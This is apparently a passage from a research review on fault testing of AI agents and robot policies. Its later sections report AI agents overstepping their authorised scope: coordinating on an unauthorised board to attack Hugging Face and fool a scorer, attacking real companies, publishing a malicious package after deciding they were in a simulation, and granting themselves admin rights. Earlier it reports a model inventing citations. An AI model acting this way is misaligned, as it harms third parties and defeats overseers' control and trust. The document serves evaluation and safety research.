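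A policy could cope with new wording because it understands language well, because it looks for a few keywords, or because it barely uses the instruction. Some of the rewordings replaced the keywords and still did little harm, so the keyword explanation is unlikely. To decide between the other two, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. The policy succeeded about as often as before in the set of tasks where the arm picks up a particular object. Its success rate dropped substantially only in the set of longer tasks.

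They then changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene, and counted only the sauce as success. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the soup.

When a policy does well with a blank instruction, the benchmark is partly responsible. The policy must be inferring the task from the scene, probably because each arrangement of objects always went with the same task in training. If a scene contains two equally likely targets, a policy without an instruction can choose the right one only half the time on average.

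The paper's claim that models ignore instructions completely is too strong. OpenVLA, an older model, fell from 76.5 to 26.8 percent when the wording changed. If it had ignored the text, its score would not have dropped. In LIBERO-MOR, OpenVLA-OFT failed almost every run when the instruction contained an irrelevant clause. Unfamiliar text may disturb the network's calculations even when the policy doesn't need its meaning to find the object. The two benchmarks may also have used differently trained versions of the policy.

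Policies had learned similar shortcuts about positions. For several models, extra objects on the table made little difference, but moving the target lowered success sharply. Starting the arm in a different pose cost the ten models an average of 60 points, and π0 fell from 94.2 to 6.6 percent. (VLALagBench found that GR00T N1.7 was similarly sensitive to where the target started.)

An ordinary fault test would not have revealed that a policy was ignoring its instructions, because a policy that succeeds equally often when its instruction is lost or late gets a perfect robustness ratio. To detect this, a tester has to decide beforehand what information the policy would still have under each fault, and treat any success that should require more information as a warning.

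Tests with black camera images are easier to interpret than tests with a blank instruction and several possible targets, where continued success has no legitimate explanation. With both cameras black, success fell to nearly zero, as it should. When only the camera overlooking the table was black, three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent of runs, because the wrist camera still showed the objects up close.

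### Successful calls with missing information

An agent can also use a tool correctly and get a response that looks complete but isn't. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (September 2026) audited scientific databases that agents reach through ToolUniverse, a collection of research tools. Programs query each database through an API, and code called a wrapper presents that API to the agent as a tool.

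For each database, a language model compared the documentation, the website, the API and the wrapper, and listed places where information might get lost. An agent then answered questions aimed at each suspected gap. Two of the researchers checked 198 of these test cases by hand, covering 15 databases, and confirmed 91 silent failures:

| Where the failure began | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| API | 52 |
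| Wrapper | 25 |
| The database itself, the agent's interpretation, or undetermined | 14 |

Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 cases, followed by problems with searching, filtering or ranking, with 20. For example, the website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows how likely each peptide is to kill microbes or damage blood cells, but its API omits these figures. ClinVar collects laboratories' assessments of genetic variants, and its API includes a field showing which assessments count towards the overall verdict. The wrapper drops that field, so an agent using it can't tell which assessments count.

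The agent received adequate information but misread it in only five cases. One involved a score from ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins bind to DNA:

$$S = -10 \log_{10} Q$$

$Q$ measures statistical significance, and smaller values mean stronger evidence. A score of 50 corresponds to $Q = 0.00001$, and at a score of 100, $Q$ is 100,000 times smaller. The agent described the score as a general measure of confidence, so a reader could easily think 100 is twice as good as 50.

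The failure rate of 46 percent (91 of 198 cases) is not an estimate of how often tools mislead agents, because the language model wrote the tests to confirm gaps it already suspected, and the researchers chose databases partly because they had found possible failures there.

Comparing clean and faulty runs wouldn't have found these gaps, because both runs use the same incomplete tool. If a database holds 10,000 matching records and the API returns only the first 1,000, the agent reports 1,000 in the clean run, and the tester takes that as the correct answer. An injector that shortens lists can test whether an agent questions a suspiciously round number of results, but testers can only discover that the list was already incomplete by comparing it with the database.

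The audit could still improve fault tests by supplying realistic silent faults. A tester could take a working tool, cut its list off at 1,000 records or remove the field that ClinVar's wrapper drops, and check whether the agent qualifies its answer. If nothing in the response indicates the omission, the tool itself needs to be fixed, and it could return the total number of matches with every partial list.

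### Correct answers from an unopened document

In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) describe choosing a model for a service at the chip maker Infineon that extracts values from datasheets, which are manufacturers' documents listing the properties of electronic components. One model, from the Qwen family, passed the accuracy check on every question without opening a datasheet, and it cited passages it had invented.

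A configuration setting meant to make the model give its final answer in a fixed format also prevented it from starting a tool call, because of how this model's software handled the setting. The model still gave correct values, probably from training data, since the datasheets are public. The accuracy check counted the runs as successes, and a person discovered the problem by reading the record of tool calls.

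Ye and Lin then wrote two rules based only on which tools an agent used. One flags a run in which the agent never opened any part of the document. The other flags a run in which the agent opened the document but used neither the text search nor the table reader, either of which it could have used to check the value.

To test the rules, they planted 50 defective runs, two for each of 25 questions. One run in each pair lacked the tools for opening the document, and the other lacked the tools for checking. They also replaced the answer in every run with a known correct one. Scoring the answers flagged none of the 50 runs, but the two rules flagged all of them.

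Both results follow from the design, as Ye and Lin acknowledge. They supplied the correct answers themselves, and the missing tools were exactly the ones the rules check for. The test doesn't show how many other defective processes the rules would catch.

The rules also flagged none of 207 ordinary runs with correct answers. If those runs were independent, we could be 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate is below about 1.4 percent. But many runs repeated the same question with the same model. Counting each combination of question and model once raises this upper limit to 4 percent, and counting each question once raises it to about 11 percent.

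A harder test left all the tools working but made them return either nothing or the datasheet of a different component. In 100 such runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 gave only eight answers, all of them wrong. Six were accurate readings of the wrong datasheet. The two rules can't flag such runs, because the agent did open and search a document. An answer key would catch them, but a live service doesn't have one.

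Injecting faults into the document tools would not have exposed the Qwen model's failure either. The model never called those tools, so no fault would have fired, as in the tool bypass cases that Iannillo and colleagues found. A tester who excluded runs without a fault, as Kraishan did, would have discarded the evidence. Results should therefore list separately the runs in which no fault fired because the agent never used the tool.

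Changing the document is a better test of whether a model is reading it. Ye and Lin altered the pressure limit in a barometer's datasheet, and Claude's answers kept matching the altered datasheet. This is good evidence that Claude was reading the datasheet, because a model answering from memory would probably have given the published limit.

Software repair has a similar problem when the tests check too little. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent systems on tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing a known security flaw. In 170 of 1,030 runs, they confirmed that the code passed the available tests but was still vulnerable. The agent had left out a necessary protection in 48 percent of these cases, introduced a new weakness in 31 percent, and provided inadequate protection in 21 percent.

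In one task, a program passed outside text to the computer's command line, which let an attacker run commands. The agent's repair limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but left the dangerous step in place. It passed because the tests used only harmless text. A single hostile input might have revealed the flaw, but tool timeouts or a smaller token budget would not have. This gap in the tests doesn't depend on the model, but the number of failures is weak evidence about current agents because all seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

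### Agents outside their authorised scope

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where each agent must attack a program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what happened.

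Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its production systems.

Wijk and colleagues consider impossible tasks an important cause. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. OpenAI's technical report on the incident puts the number of tasks that no model had ever solved at 198 of 898, or 22 percent. These made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

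$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

That ratio doesn't isolate the effect of impossibility, since an agent also spends longer on a task it can't solve. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. A tight token budget, a standard shortage test, might therefore have made these agents look safer.

The agents mostly aimed to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol classified 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour as interested in the scorer. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents also expected the scorer to check the record of their actions for signs of cheating, but according to Wijk and colleagues, it did not.

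Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and it continued. A few held back, including one that vetoed a plan to email a real person, but the investigators found no attempt to alert a human.

People also had an earlier chance to intervene, on 27 June, when OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about suspicious activity from agents in an ExploitGym evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Because the alert worked, a fault test of the monitoring software alone would not have revealed the problem, but the exercises for operations staff that AWS recommends might have.

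Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different cause, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner that left the internet available during tests. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to the systems of real organisations. The models had instructions to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text, and the prompt described their environment as a simulation without internet access.

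| Model | What it did | When signs emerged that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name | recognised this in all four runs and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | suspected this early on, then decided it was in a simulation |
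| Internal research model (one run) | couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application | concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic sees the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, though it also considers Mythos 5's behaviour less than ideal. The newest of the three models was the only one to stop, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from this because the models faced different situations.

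In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the open connection was a fault. It made the model's information about its surroundings wrong (an error), and the model attacked a real company (a failure). Tool benchmarks don't list this fault. The faults they list take something away from the agent, such as a response, a permission or a correct value. Here the model had more access than its instructions described, and every call it made over that connection worked normally.

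A tester could inject this fault safely by giving an agent access to a sealed copy of a system that its instructions forbid it to use. The result is meaningful only if the instructions are explicit. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden text, and the company thinks a clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

### Can a broken tool provoke overreach?

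Ordinary fault tests might still have given some warning of these incidents. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that they had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings, particularly when expected tools or internet access were missing or not working properly.

In one training task, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but it couldn't open them because it had no internet access. It tried to compromise an internal server to get online. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a test website that offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time.

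The Anthropic incidents fit this pattern, because the intended target was hard or impossible to reach in five of the six runs. Judging whether this raised the risk would also require knowing how often targets were unreachable in the other 141,000 runs. If that happened often, most agents that faced an unreachable target must have reacted harmlessly.

The website example shows why the scoring matters. The post ended up with the right time, so the agent received a reward in training, which could make it more likely to do the same again. A fault test that counts only completed tasks would make the same mistake:

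| After the tool fails, the agent | Score for the task alone | Score that includes actions |
|---|---|---|
| finds a permitted alternative | pass | pass |
| completes the task by exceeding its permissions | pass | fail |
| stops and reports the problem | fail | pass, if no permitted way exists |
| exceeds its permissions and doesn't complete the task | fail | fail, with the violation recorded |

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its original level when the model ran with the software and instructions of OpenAI's coding product. This suggests that results from a bare research setup may not carry over to the finished product. But the software and instructions changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them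 helped.

The comparison also doesn't show whether broken tools cause overreach, because it didn't vary whether the tools worked. To find out, a tester could run the same tasks with a working tool and with a failing one, place a sealed, forbidden system within reach, and count how often agents enter it. If overreach rose from 1 to 3 percent of runs, the tester would need about 770 runs with each tool for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 percent would take about 7,800 runs with each. A small test that finds no overreach is therefore weak evidence of safety, as with rare critical faults in driving.

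### Mistaking the real world for a test

Fault tests also rely on an agent behaving the same way in a test as in normal use. In the run with the malicious package, Mythos 5 first reasoned correctly that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. When automated security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted participants in the exercise.

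These incidents concern whether models recognise real systems, so they provide no direct evidence about whether models recognise injected faults. Some injected faults would be easy to spot, though. For example, the injector used by Iannillo and colleagues scattered random values through an answer, which few real tools would do. An agent that suspects a test might be more careful than usual, so the test would overstate its reliability. It might also take more risks because it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 did.

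A tester could check whether injected faults look artificial by showing a model equal numbers of recorded real failures and injected ones and asking it to tell them apart. If it is right about half the time, the faults give it no usable clue. The tester could also measure how suspecting a test affects behaviour by running the same fault with and without a hint that it is an exercise, then comparing what the agents do. Searching the agents' written reasoning for remarks about tests would also help, but an agent can suspect a test without writing it down.

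Making injected faults more realistic could lead an agent that has seen many of them in tests to treat a real outage as another test. Anthropic points out that cybersecurity tests often contain realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence to a model that the target is real. The agent's instructions should therefore set limits that apply whether or not it believes it is being tested.
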